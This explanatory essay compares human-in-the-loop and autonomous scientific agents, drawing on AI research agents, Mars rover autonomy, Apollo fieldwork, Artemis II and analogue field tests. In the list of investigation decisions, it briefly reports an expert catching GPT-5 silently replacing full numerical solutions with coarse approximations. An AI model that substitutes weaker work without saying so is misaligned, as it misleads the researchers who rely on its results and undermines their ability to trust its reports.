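# When a human in the loop improves the work of autonomous scientific agents

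## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a scientific agent?

An autonomous scientific agent is a machine that selects and carries out steps of an investigation without a person specifying each one. Some explore other planets, and others work in laboratories or entirely inside computers. An early example was Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. People take part in the work of all such machines, and engineers describe a person's role by its relation to the machine's loop, the repeated cycle of observing, choosing an action and carrying it out.

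NASA's rover Perseverance is one example. For more than two years after it landed on Mars in February 2021, a team on Earth fixed the times of its activities in advance. On 5 October 2023, software on the rover called On Board Planner began adjusting those times based on current conditions on Mars and how long each activity actually took (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The team still decides what the activities are.

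The other kind of machine relevant here is the AI research agent, an autonomous scientific agent built on a language model, which plans studies, runs code or experiments and reports results. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built one called The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. A user names an area of machine learning. The agent then generates ideas, searches the literature and drops any idea too close to existing work. It writes and runs the code for its experiments, writes a paper on the results and reviews it. The team submitted three of the agent's papers to a 2025 workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, though that threshold was modest, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team withdrew the paper, as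 it had planned to do with any AI-generated paper.

### In the loop, on the loop, and out of it

Keeping a human in the loop means that the agent must wait at certain points for a person's decision before it continues. A fixed point where the agent stops for human review is called a checkpoint. Spaceflight engineers use the term "ground in the loop" when a spacecraft waits for a decision from Earth. Rovers still depend heavily on these decisions because their onboard autonomy is limited, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024).

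With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches and may interrupt. It carries on if the person never answers, whereas an agent with a human in the loop stops. Under full autonomy, nobody approves or interrupts anything between the start and the finished product.

Many AI research agents let the user choose how closely to supervise them. SAGA, the system in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), has a co-pilot mode in which scientists accept or revise both the agent's new objectives and its analysis of results at every iteration. In semi-pilot mode they review only the analysis, and in autopilot they review nothing. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from topic to paper into 23 stages. Its agent can run through all of them alone, wait for approval at every one, or pause at three checkpoints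 (literature screening, experiment design and a final quality review). Another option, SmartPause, stops the agent when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher, so the agent pauses more at stages where the researcher often overrules it.

*PaperClaw* (2026) is closer to the on-the-loop pattern. Its agent starts with a research domain and produces a finished paper. A user can step in at any point to propose a hypothesis or ask for an explanation, but doesn't have to. Any human input after the start counts as an intervention if it changes, approves or stops what the agent does.

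Agents described as "fully autonomous" usually still involve people at the start and end of the work. Lu and colleagues gave The AI Scientist the theme of the workshop and picked out its most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit them. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, defines autonomy more strictly, using three nested loops: computation, physical experiment, and the choice of new scientific questions. An agent's autonomy is the outermost loop it can reliably complete without a mandatory human decision. An agent that runs a thousand simulations unaided but needs approval for each physical experiment has closed only the computation loop.

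### Supervisory control and levels of automation

The ideas behind these arrangements come from work on remote machinery. In teleoperation, a person controls a distant machine directly and sees the view from it. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown that a time delay makes this difficult, because the operator has to make a small movement, wait to see its effect, and then make the next.

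Supervisory control was the way around communication delay. A person sets goals and limits, and the machine closes the fast inner loop by sensing the effects of its own actions and correcting them without asking. In Sheridan's account, the human passes down goals, constraints, plans and contingencies, and receives reports of progress and difficulty, with raw sensor data on request. His strict definition, which *Supervisory control* quotes, requires "a computer that itself closes an autonomous control loop". The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) likewise distinguishes an operator who controls every movement continuously from one who directs a robot with partial autonomy. Sheridan adds that the method has advantages even without a delay, since a robot hand about to drop an object may need to react faster than a distant operator can.

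The Perseverance rover works this way. Scientists and engineers agree on the activities for the next planning cycle, often one Martian day (about 24 hours and 40 minutes), and send up a plan. According to slides from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2022), which operates the rover for NASA, the onboard software then works out when each activity can run given the predicted energy and data volume. It also wakes the rover and lets it sleep, heats parts when needed, and starts or aborts activities. The outer loop, in which people study the results and write a new plan, runs far more slowly than the software's inner loop.

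A scientific agent with a human in the loop has no single degree of autonomy. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers treat four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can mix levels. For example, a rover may drive itself with very little help while people make nearly every choice about where it should go. They proposed choosing the levels mainly by their effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision. They put human performance first because, they argued, automation changes people's work instead of merely removing it, and can require new coordination.

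### Eight decisions in an investigation

Four functions are enough to describe the work of a control room, but an investigation has more steps. It can be divided into eight decisions, and a person, the agent, or both together may make each one.

1. *Choosing the question.* NASA sent Perseverance to Jezero Crater, the site of an ancient lake, because it might hold signs of past life. The AI Scientist generated its own research ideas within the theme that people had given it.
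2. *Choosing where to look.* Science teams select the sites that the rover Curiosity visits, mainly from orbital data, as *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) explains. In AutoResearchClaw a dedicated agent finds the datasets and the existing methods to compare against.
3. *Designing the test.* The Mars team specifies each observation, down to a picture of a given rock from a given angle, in the procedure that *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) sets out. AutoResearchClaw has three agents argue over an idea until a fourth can reduce it to between two and four falsifiable hypotheses.
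4. *Carrying it out.* Perseverance has driven a record 45.22 km, which Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, credits to AutoNav, its hazard-detecting driving system. AutoResearchClaw runs its experimental code in a sealed environment with no network access.
5. *Handling faults.* Perseverance adjusts its schedule when an activity fails or ends early or late, as Chien, Waldram and colleagues (2024) describe. When an experiment crashes, AutoResearchClaw diagnoses the failure, repairs the code and tries again.
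6. *Noticing the unexpected.* Software called AEGIS picks rocks out of Perseverance's images by criteria such as size, shape and brightness, and takes follow-up measurements, according to the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025). An expert modelling thermonuclear burn with GPT-5 caught the model swapping full numerical solutions for coarse approximations, in a case that Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, retell.
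7. *Interpreting results.* Perseverance drilled a core from a rock named Cheyava Falls, and scientists on Earth have to judge whether the rock's features point to ancient microbes. In AutoResearchClaw a second panel of agents separates the claims that the results support from those they do not.
8. *Deciding what to claim or when to stop.* Mission scientists set milestones two to three months ahead, which limits how long a rover can stay at one site. PaperClaw halts by itself once the evidence covers enough of the main result it set out to show, and then writes the paper.

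These categories overlap. AEGIS would fit equally well under choosing where to look, and because people set its criteria beforehand, it can detect only the kinds of rock that someone thought to describe. *Space AI* (2025) calls this pattern conservative autonomy, in which the software selects targets or adapts measurements while the team is out of contact, within bounds that people authorised earlier. Fully autonomous hypothesis generation was not yet in operational use in space.

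An AI research agent can already make all eight decisions, well or badly, so where to involve a human is a design choice. *HLER* (2026), a system for empirical economics, involves people at three gates, where they select hypotheses, evaluate intermediate results and decide whether a manuscript deserves further work. A scientist using *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) can select a hypothesis, direct a single analysis or audit a finished run without changing the rest of the pipeline. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. Many builders of such systems share this view, but it concerns how research ought to be organised, and only a comparison of outcomes can test whether keeping people in these roles also produces better research.

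### What counts as an improvement

"Better" can refer to at least five things. A finding may be more likely to be correct, or it may matter more if it is correct. The work may take less time, or use less money, computing and human attention. It may also be safer, with less risk of wrecking a rover or harming people and systems outside the project.

A system can easily improve on one of these measures without improving on another. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that before On Board Planner, operators built tightly constrained schedules from conservative models of how much energy and time each activity would use. Such caution guards against running short, but it leaves a rover idle whenever an activity finishes early. Onboard planning has raised Perseverance's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another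 planet* (Aerospace America, 2026). This is a gain in output per sol and doesn't show whether the rover is studying the right rocks.

Human input had a different effect in The AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues report that the system would have produced the same three papers without their selection by hand, but along with other papers and at a greater total cost. Their selection therefore saved money and presumably raised the average quality of what the reviewers saw, but it didn't make any individual paper more correct. Passing review also didn't establish that the work was important. The team's own researchers judged that one of the papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

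A gain for one project can also be a loss for science as a whole. Emami and colleagues cite a study in which AI-augmented research yielded three times as many papers while the diversity of topics fell by 5%. An arrangement that works well in routine operation may also do badly when the automation fails, so *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, treats performance in these two conditions as separate outcomes.

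Emami and colleagues put the balance into a deliberately simple formula. For a team of humans *H* and agents *A*,

U(H, A) = CA(H, A) − CD(H, A)

Here *U* is the overall utility of the team. *CA*, the collaboration advantage, compares the team's performance with that of its best member working alone. *CD*, the collaboration disadvantage, is the utility lost to communication and coordination, and it is never negative. A human who adds nothing therefore lowers the team's utility, because the team still has to communicate and coordinate with them.

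They also ran a small experiment that comes close to isolating the harm done by interruptions. An agent built on GPT-5-mini attempted ten research tasks, each from idea to report. When it could not ask a user anything, it scored 0.39. When instructed to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24. Each question received an automatic prompt to continue, so the agent was interrupted without receiving any expertise. Ten tasks and one small model are not enough to establish the size of the effect, and a knowledgeable person answering the questions might have reversed it.

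Keeping a human in the loop can make an agent wait. Latency is the time between when the agent needs a decision and when it receives the answer. A message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020). A researcher who doesn't read the agent's question until the next morning delays it far longer, even if the agent runs on a computer in the same building. *Agentic Discovery* (2025) argues that human decisions, such as setting objectives and designing experiments, increasingly limit the rate of discovery as the other steps speed up.

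If a project needs *T* hours of machine work and waits an average of *L* hours for a human at each of *n* checkpoints, it takes *T* + *nL* hours. If a researcher using AutoResearchClaw takes an hour to answer each time, approval at all 23 stages adds 23 hours, and approval at three checkpoints adds three. With a human on the loop, the agent keeps working while the human watches, so the *nL* hours of waiting disappear. But if the human needs an hour to respond, the agent has an hour in which to pursue a mistake or take an irreversible step.

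## What did astronauts add that probes and rovers did not?

There is almost no wait for a human decision when the human is at the site. People have explored another world in person only during NASA's Apollo programme, when twelve astronauts walked on the Moon in six landings between 1969 and 1972. Machines have done all other surface exploration of the Moon and Mars.

*Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency* (Crawford, 2012) compares astronauts with robotic probes and rovers and concludes that people are far more efficient explorers. The Apollo crews brought back 382 kg of rock and soil from more than 2,000 places. Three Soviet robotic landers, Luna 16, 20 and 24, brought back 0.32 kg from three sites. The crew of Apollo 17 drove 35.7 km in three days, while NASA's rover Opportunity took eight years to cover 34.4 km on Mars. All six Apollo crews spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon,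 only 3.4 of them outside.

Crawford also quotes Steve Squyres, who led the science for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. Squyres wrote that most things the rovers could do in a perfect sol "a human explorer could do in less than a minute". A sol has about 1,480 minutes, so a human would be some 1,500 times faster. This was an informed guess, and field tests on Earth have measured lower ratios.

Robots have improved since 2012. China's Chang'e 5 returned 1.73 kg of lunar material in 2020, and Chang'e 6 returned 1.94 kg from the far side in 2024. The five robotic missions that have returned lunar samples brought back about 4 kg in all, roughly a hundredth of the Apollo total. No mission has yet brought a sample back from Mars. Perseverance set its distance record in less than six years, at about twice Opportunity's average pace, but the Apollo 17 crew covered some 500 times as much ground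 per day as the rover.

Some of the difference in driving comes from the distance to Mars, not from the lack of a driver on board. Lunokhod 2, a Soviet rover that a crew on Earth steered by television, covered about 39 km on the Moon in roughly four months in 1973. Its signals took only 1.3 seconds each way.

### What the paper count measures

Crawford divided the number of peer-reviewed papers from each set of missions by the days spent on the surface. By this measure, Apollo was more than a thousand times as productive as the rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

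Most of that ratio comes from dividing by days worked. The two rovers had together worked for 5,162 days, 413 times as long as the Apollo crews. A thousandfold lead per day therefore means only about 2.4 times as many papers in total, and even a ten-thousandfold lead would mean only 24 times as many. Each extra day that a rover survives also lowers its papers per day unless publication keeps pace. Researchers had also had forty years to publish papers on Apollo and only eight to publish on the rovers, although Crawford found that Apollo papers were still appearing at least as fast as rover papers.

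The Luna landers are a bigger problem for Crawford's argument. They produced the second-highest number of papers, more than the Mars rovers, though each spent only about a day on the Moon. Crawford left them out of the per-day comparison because they couldn't move and so did no fieldwork. Had he included them, they would have scored more than 1,500 times as high as Spirit and Opportunity. No astronaut was involved and nobody chose which rocks to collect, so a high score per day can come simply from quickly bringing home material for laboratories to study for decades.

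Crawford says the Luna result shows the importance of returning samples, but argues that human missions will always bring back more material, and of more kinds. His count also probably misses some Apollo papers, because he searched titles and abstracts for mission names in a database that omits some geological journals. And it gives a minor analysis the same weight as a discovery.

### Which decisions the astronauts made

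An episode from Apollo 15 illustrates what the crews' judgement contributed. On 1 August 1971 David Scott and James Irwin were working at Spur Crater, which they had identified from a distance by the blocks on its rim, when they found a pale rock made almost entirely of the mineral plagioclase. Scott recognised it as anorthosite from his field training in California, according to AmericaSpace's *‘Lifted Up On A Pedestal’* (2016). NASA's *Genesis Rock* quotes him telling Mission Control, "I think we found what we came for."

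Geologists on Earth had made the larger decisions beforehand. They suspected that the Moon's first crust was anorthosite, partly because of data from the robotic lander Surveyor 7 and tiny fragments in the Apollo 11 samples, and they chose the landing site in the hope of finding some. Scott decided which of the rocks around him to take. The crew hailed the rock as a relic of the Moon's beginning, but laboratory analysis showed that it was old without being primordial. The following February, the robotic probe Luna 20 scooped up fragments of anorthosite from another part of the lunar highlands without anyone choosing them. Scott's training produced a much larger and better specimen, but a robot could also find that kind of rock.

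Scott's other well-known sample was unplanned. Driving back to the lander the day before, he noticed a dark basalt full of holes left by gas bubbles. The crew were short of time and he expected Houston to refuse another stop, so he said he needed to fix his seatbelt. Irwin kept Houston occupied by describing the surroundings while Scott fetched the rock. The sampling took about a minute and 40 seconds, according to the annotated transcript in Vice. The rock, now sample 15016, is called the "Seatbelt Basalt" in NASA's *Apollo 15 Lunar Surface Journal*. Scott changed the plan without asking Houston when he noticed something unexpected, and he would probably have left without the rock if he had asked.

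From photographs, geologists had expected Apollo 16's landing site in the Descartes highlands to be volcanic. John Young and Charles Duke instead found breccias, rocks made of fragments that meteorite impacts had broken and welded together, almost everywhere they stopped. They could tell Houston so during their first moonwalk. Laboratory analysis of soil scooped up by a robot might eventually have shown that the geologists were wrong, but a single scoop would have left open the possibility that the landing spot was unrepresentative.

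Geologists in Houston also took part, following the moonwalks by television. At Plum Crater they asked for a particular large rock, which Duke then collected. At 11.7 kg, it is the heaviest single rock from any Apollo mission. So people on Earth sometimes decided where to look even with astronauts at the site. This delayed the crew very little, because the total signal delay for a question and its answer was under three seconds.

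The best example of on-the-spot judgement comes from Apollo 17. In December 1972, Harrison Schmitt, the only professional geologist to walk on the Moon, noticed orange soil at the rim of Shorty Crater. During that single stop, he designed a test and helped carry it out, digging a trench across the soil with Eugene Cernan and driving a tube into the ground to extract a core. In NASA's *Artemis II Lunar Science* (2026), a podcast interview, the planetary scientist Kelsey Young credits his observation of the colour with getting the sample collected at all. Schmitt first thought volcanic gases had altered the soil, but laboratory work showed that it consisted of glass beads from a lava fountain that erupted more than 3.5 billion years ago.

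The same episode shows how much a human observation can depend on lighting. Ronald Evans also saw the orange patch from orbit. Young recounts that after Schmitt and Cernan rejoined Evans, the three passed over the site again and none of them could see it, because the Sun was shining from a different angle.

Astronauts also failed at tasks that a map would have made easy. In February 1971, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell of Apollo 14 climbed towards the rim of Cone Crater, where they hoped to collect rock that the impact had thrown out from deep below. The rolling ground hid the rim, and they couldn't work out where they were. Mission control gave them an extra half hour, but they turned back without seeing into the crater. Later mapping showed that they had been about 30 metres from the edge.

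NASA's podcast explains that Apollo crews on the Moon struggled to judge distance, because it has no trees or roads for scale and its surface curves more sharply than Earth's. They estimated distances in lengths of their own shadows, which the team on Earth converted into metres. The difficulty caused little scientific loss on Apollo 14, because the two astronauts had already collected rocks that came from the crater.

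Astronauts who repaired the Hubble Space Telescope, which orbits Earth, faced different decisions. Crews visited it five times between 1993 and 2009. On the first visit they installed optics to correct for a misshapen main mirror, but engineers on the ground had diagnosed the fault and designed the remedy years earlier. In 2009 Michael Massimino couldn't undo a bolt on a handrail that blocked access to a broken instrument. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested how much force would break the rail loose, and he then tore it off by hand. In these repairs the astronauts contributed manual skill more than scientific judgement, and they handled faults with help from the ground.

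### Hands, wheels, a return trip and judgement

Apollo's advantage therefore had at least four sources, and only one of them concerns who should make decisions.

Hands matter most for delicate or awkward work. Stahl (2025), in *Why send people back to the Moon?*, gives the example of an astronaut adjusting a seismometer until it sits in perfect contact with the ground. Crawford adds deep drilling, but the record on that is mixed. Scott and Irwin had so much trouble extracting their deep core that they had to skip a planned visit to a group of hills, while the uncrewed Luna 24 drilled about two metres down and returned its core to Earth.

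Astronauts were mobile because they had a car and a driver who could see potholes in time to avoid them. Their spacecraft had to bring them home, so it also had room to carry rocks back. Crawford points out that robots are cheaper partly because most of them never return.

Two kinds of Soviet robot help separate these factors. The Luna sample landers, which stayed where they landed and had no human choosing rocks, produced more papers than the Lunokhod rovers, which human drivers controlled almost live. The landers returned samples and the rovers did not. This is far from a controlled experiment, because the Lunokhods' instruments were primitive by later standards, but it suggests that returning samples explains much of Apollo's lead in publications, and that human judgement contributed mainly by making the samples more varied. Apollo's 382 kg of samples would have been much less useful scientifically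 if they had all come from one spot instead of 2,000 places.

The lunar geologist Paul Spudis put more weight on judgement. Writing in Smithsonian magazine's *Human Spaceflight*, he argued that a rover can be built to collect a sample but "cannot be designed to collect the *correct* sample". He noted that after five years of work by Spirit and Opportunity, scientists still couldn't draw a simple geological cross-section of either landing site, and he thought a geologist could have learned more in an afternoon.

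Geologists on Earth directed Spirit and Opportunity by radio, choosing where the rovers went and what they examined. Spudis, who had done fieldwork both in person and by remote control, held that cameras lose resolution, depth and peripheral vision, and that a robot can't easily break a rock to look at a fresh surface. A geologist on foot can also form an idea, test it on the next outcrop and discard it within minutes. Mars scientists can reason in the same way, but each test takes them at least one Martian day. On this view, being on site improves a geologist's judgement by providing better observations and many more chances to revise a hypothesis, even if the geologist is no wiser than the team on Earth.

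### The case for sending only robots

Many prominent space scientists have considered human exploration a poor use of money. Spudis names James Van Allen, who discovered Earth's radiation belts, and Carl Sagan among them. In a 2004 essay, *Is Human Spaceflight Obsolete?*, Van Allen argued that robotic spacecraft had made almost all of the space programme's important scientific advances, and he doubted that sending people was worth the expense and danger.

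In *Human spaceflight* (2009), David Clements and Crawford argued opposite sides of the debate over sending astronauts or robots into space. Clements pointed out that robots had by then reached every planet in the solar system, while Apollo had explored six small areas of the Moon. He argued that because a crewed mission must put safety first, managers cut the science when money runs short. He estimated that for the price of one human mission to Mars, NASA could send about 600 rovers like Spirit and Opportunity and carry out something close to a geological survey of the whole planet.

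Clements was unimpressed even by the servicing of Hubble. The telescope originally cost about $1.5 billion and the servicing missions another $3–4.5 billion, enough to launch two or three more Hubbles. Crawford answered that without servicing, Hubble would have had a much shorter life and been far less versatile. The repairs greatly improved the telescope, but replacements might still have been the better purchase.

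Crawford's reply on Apollo was to separate the cost of its science from the cost of the programme. The United States went to the Moon for geopolitical reasons and would have paid for the rockets anyway. His estimates, in 2011 dollars, look like this when divided by the number of landing sites:

| Programme | Total cost | Sites | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, whole programme | $175 billion | 6 | $29 billion |
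| Apollo, science only | $2.09 billion | 6 | $348 million |
| Mars Pathfinder | $374 million | 1 | $374 million |
| Spirit and Opportunity, first 90 days | $982 million | 2 | $491 million |
| Curiosity | $2.5 billion | 1 | $2.5 billion |

Crawford also argues that missions like Apollo are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as robots and only 10 to 100 times as expensive, so they would be worth their full cost. But this compares work per day with the cost of an entire mission. Apollo cost about 180 times as much as Spirit and Opportunity and, as calculated above, produced between 2.4 and 24 times as many papers, so the rovers produced far more papers per dollar. If only the cost of the science counts, Apollo cost about twice as much as the rovers and produced at least as many papers per dollar. His case is therefore strong when astronauts are going anyway, but much weaker when the science budget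 has to pay to send them.

The other disagreement is over how robots will develop. Crawford cites Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, for the view that they will become smaller and cheaper. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) goes further and suggests that a robot may one day produce as much value per hour as a person, at far lower cost. Crawford answers that Mars rovers have in fact become larger and more expensive because they must cross rough ground. He sees little use for a matchbox-sized rover, however intelligent, if it can't get past stones.

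Later missions support both sides. NASA's estimate for returning samples from Mars rose from the $6.5 billion that Crawford quoted to as much as $11 billion in 2024. But India landed a small rover near the Moon's south pole in 2023 for about $75 million, though it drove only about 100 metres. Crawford doesn't draw this conclusion, but if greater intelligence would do as little for a small rover as his matchbox argument claims, much of the human advantage must lie in the body and the equipment that comes with it rather than in better decisions.

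### What the Artemis II crew saw

In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first crew to go there since Apollo 17. *Large-scale Morphology of the Optical F-corona from a Total Solar Eclipse Observation* (2026) puts their closest approach at about 6,545 km from the surface. Because they didn't land, they had no rocks to collect and no rover to drive, so the flight came closer than Apollo to testing what human eyes and judgement add by themselves.

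Scientists on Earth chose the targets and ranked them by scientific value and visibility. The astronauts observed in pairs. In the NASA interview, Young, who led the science team, recalls them saying that each person's remarks sharpened what the other saw. She could question them directly from Mission Control. Jeremy Hansen described green hues on the volcanic Aristarchus Plateau, and nobody reported the same green anywhere else. At Ohm crater, the crew saw the ejected material change in colour and brightness along the crater's rays, a sign that the impact had dug through distinct layers of rock.

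The astronauts' most surprising observation was of flashes from meteoroids striking the dark part of the Moon. Young's team had made these flashes a top priority, but she hadn't expected the crew to see any. When Victor Glover reported some, she asked whether he might mean bright spots, and he confirmed they were flashes. NASA initially announced six. After ruling out cosmic rays and reflections from the spacecraft, the science team confirmed five, according to the NASA text in Slashdot's *NASA Releases Data from Artemis II Moon Mission* (2026). The crew's notes in NASA's *Artemis II Crew Moon Photo Annotations* (2026) show that two of the five had more than one witness and the other three had only one each.

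Telescopes on Earth can watch for flashes only on the near side, so sightings from beyond the Moon are valuable. But five flashes in less than an hour give only a rough estimate of how often impacts occur, since the true average for such a period could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twelve. The space writer Jatan Mehta makes a similar objection in jatan.space's *Did NASA’s Artemis II mission really do lunar science*, arguing that dedicated instruments need to watch for months or years.

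He is also unimpressed by the colours. He writes that scientists already knew about them in greater detail from orbiters and had used that knowledge to tell the crew what to look for. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon for more than 15 years from about a hundredth of the crew's distance, and other orbiters record infrared light and X-rays that astronauts cannot see. Human memory is another weakness, as the science team had 20 minutes to question the crew about the flyby before the astronauts' memories began to fade.

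Young calls the astronauts' observations a complement to other missions, not a replacement, and doesn't claim that the crew outperformed the orbiters. She says the flight was also meant to teach scientists how to work with a crew. NASA's *Artemis II Preliminary Lunar Science Report* (2026) came out in October alongside more than 800 gigabytes of data. David (2026), in *Artemis II Moon Flyby*, expects any major results to come later, in scientific papers. One early paper, the study of the Sun's outer atmosphere that gives the flyby distance, analyses a single photograph from the crew. It shows that the flight produced usable data, but an automatic camera in the same place could have taken a similar picture.

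## How much better are people than rovers in side-by-side field tests?

Comparing Apollo with the Mars rovers is difficult because the missions differed in destination, decade, budget and payload. An analogue field test allows a fairer comparison by giving people and a rover the same job at the same site on Earth, chosen for its resemblance to the Moon or Mars. Geologists can return to the site afterwards to check which team interpreted the rocks correctly, which nobody can yet do on Mars.

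### How much faster people work

In July 2002, a NASA team ran a side-by-side test at the Haughton impact crater in the Canadian Arctic. Planners could estimate the cost of a mission but had very little data on how much science each way of exploring would return, so Glass, Briggs and colleagues (2003) set out to collect some in *Evaluation of human vs. teleoperated robotic performance in field geology tasks*. Geologists in spacesuits worked through a range of exploration tasks, and operators at NASA's Ames Research Center in California did the same with a teleoperated rover. Crawford notes that this rover had simulated AI abilities that he didn't expect on real missions before 2015. From the early results, Glass and colleagues inferred that people would be 10 to 100 times as productive per unit of time as future robots controlled from Earth.

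Snook, Glass and colleagues (2007), in *Integrated analog mission design for planetary exploration with humans and robots*, asked whether an advanced robot with operators nearby could be almost as productive as an astronaut hampered by a spacesuit. At Haughton, the robot was far less productive.

Even so, a ratio of 10 to 100 is far below the 1,500 implied by Squyres's remark about a perfect sol. Crawford attributes most of the difference to live control of the test rovers, which is more efficient than sending instructions and waiting. Signal delay rules out live control on Mars, so he expects a rover there to compare even worse with a human.

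A later exercise in Utah gives this argument little support. In 2016 the Canadian Space Agency led a rehearsal of a mission to bring samples back from Mars. A remote team planned a rover's work one Martian day at a time, aiming to find the sample with the most organic carbon, a stand-in for signs of life. *Geological Evaluation of the MSRAD Field Site by a Human Field Party* (Beaty, Hipkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a group of geologists had the same goal and one day on foot. The researchers recorded everything the geologists said, tracked them by GPS, and compared their decisions with the rover team's daily logs. The geologists worked out the basic order of the rock layers in 15 minutes and were about 50 times as efficient overall as the rover team.

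That figure falls in the middle of the Haughton range, although the Utah rover team planned in sols and the Haughton operators drove in real time. The two tests don't show the large extra penalty that Crawford predicted, but neither measurement is precise enough to refute him, and the Utah exercise included a period of unusually rapid data collection.

The Utah ratio comes from one team on one day, so we can't tell how much it would vary with other geologists or at another site. The ground was also easy, a gently undulating plot of 200 by 200 metres that people could mostly see within minutes of arriving. Rougher ground would slow people down but might stop a rover altogether, so the ratio could rise or fall.

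These ratios also compare only rates of work, and a rover can work for years. If people are 50 times as fast, the 5,162 days that Spirit and Opportunity had worked by the end of 2011 equal about 103 days of human fieldwork. At the bottom of the Haughton range, those days equal 516 days of fieldwork. At Squyres's ratio of 1,500, they equal 3.4 days, which is as long as the Apollo crews spent outside on the Moon.

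### Whether the rover teams got the geology right

A slow remote team can still draw fairly accurate conclusions. In 1999 a remote team directed a rover called Marsokhod at Silver Lake in California, and field geologists then mapped and sampled the same site. *Geological analysis of the Silver Lake Marsokhod field test* (Grin, Reagan and colleagues, 2001) reports that the remote team interpreted the site's past and present climate, geological history and living things relatively accurately, even though early decisions and mechanical problems had confined the rover to a small area for the first five days. Some of the team's errors came from the scientists' prior expectations. The more serious ones came from images with too little detail, a poor grasp of the topography and misread infrared data.

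The Utah rover team also did well on the main questions. Caudill, Osinski and colleagues (2019), in *Field and laboratory validation of remote rover operations Science Team findings*, checked the team's conclusions by mapping the site on foot and analysing samples in the laboratory. The team had correctly concluded that rivers and lakes laid down the rocks and had identified most of the minerals.

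The rover team missed details that they would have found on a short walk. They ruled out carbonate as the material of some scattered white lumps, which they nicknamed "potatoes", but never recognised them as tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash. Larger outcrops of tuff, which were much easier to identify, stood less than ten metres from the rover's route, on ground it couldn't reach. The team also underestimated how widespread gypsum was, because thick veins of it lay a few centimetres below the surface. When the scientists visited the site, they realised they had never properly grasped its scale, despite having laser measurements and software for visualising the terrain.

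Beaty and colleagues add that the geologists on foot found a marker bed that the remote team missed. Marker beds are distinctive layers that geologists use to match rock sequences in different places, so missing one weakens the whole reconstruction. The two teams drew different sequences of layers for the same plot. *Learning from Traditional Field Geology and 2016 CANMARS Rover-Based Remote Science Operations* (2017) notes that each team chose its top-priority samples based on its own interpretation of the site. A mistake in reading the layers could therefore lead to a poor choice of sample.

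However, the rover team's most consequential misjudgement probably had little to do with working remotely. The team ranked greenish mudstones as the best place to look for organic carbon, reasoning that they had formed in still water with little oxygen. Laboratory analysis found no more carbon in the mudstones than in the sandstones and conglomerates, and every sample from the site contained only about a hundredth of the amount that would make a rock organic-rich. The team's reasoning was standard geology, and someone standing on the mudstone could easily have made the same choice.

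A 2022 test in Iceland had a similar result. Two people acted as the rover at a cliff on the Tjörnes peninsula, taking only the measurements that off-site colleagues requested, while another team studied the cliff by ordinary field methods. AAS Nova's *Identifying Rocks* (2022) reports that the rover team could usually tell volcanic layers from sedimentary ones. The field team was more accurate and detailed, and could explain how the layers fitted together, perhaps because its members could follow a layer sideways and view it from various distances. *Using Rover-Analogous Instrumentation to Discriminate Between Volcanic and Sedimentary Process* reports that cross-bedding, the slanted layering that wind or flowing water leaves in sediment, appears to have an ideal viewing distance and angle.

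In all three places, the rover teams got the broad history right but missed some of the detail. Being 50 times slower doesn't make a team proportionally less accurate.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it could be because the judges knew whose work they were judging. In Utah, the field team that checked the rover team's conclusions had earlier carried out that team's commands and collected its samples. The organisers did hide the location from the remote scientists, who could otherwise have looked up earlier studies of the area. *Remotely sensed geology from lander-based to orbital perspectives* (Jolliff, Knoll and colleagues, 2002) describes the same precaution in a NASA rover test in 2000. But hiding the location doesn't stop judges from favouring the people who were on site.

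### People who played the rover

When a rover breaks down during a test, as Marsokhod did, it is hard to tell whether the machine or the way people directed it was to blame. The GeoHeuristic Operational Strategies Test (GHOST), a series of field tests that included the one in Iceland, avoids this problem by replacing the rover with a person. The person carries a camera and portable instruments similar to a rover's, takes only the observations that a science team orders, and must not use their own geological knowledge. A separate "Tiger Team" studies the site in the ordinary way, with hand lenses and hammers.

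*Testing Mars-inspired operational strategies for semi-autonomous rovers on the Moon* (Yingst, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes the first of these tests, at an old volcanic plug in New Mexico. Two scientists commanded the "rover" using a procedure from Spirit and Opportunity. They sat at the site but could base their decisions only on the rover's data. Two geologists formed the Tiger Team. The organisers reshuffled the teams between the practice day and the test day so that neither would have the better experts.

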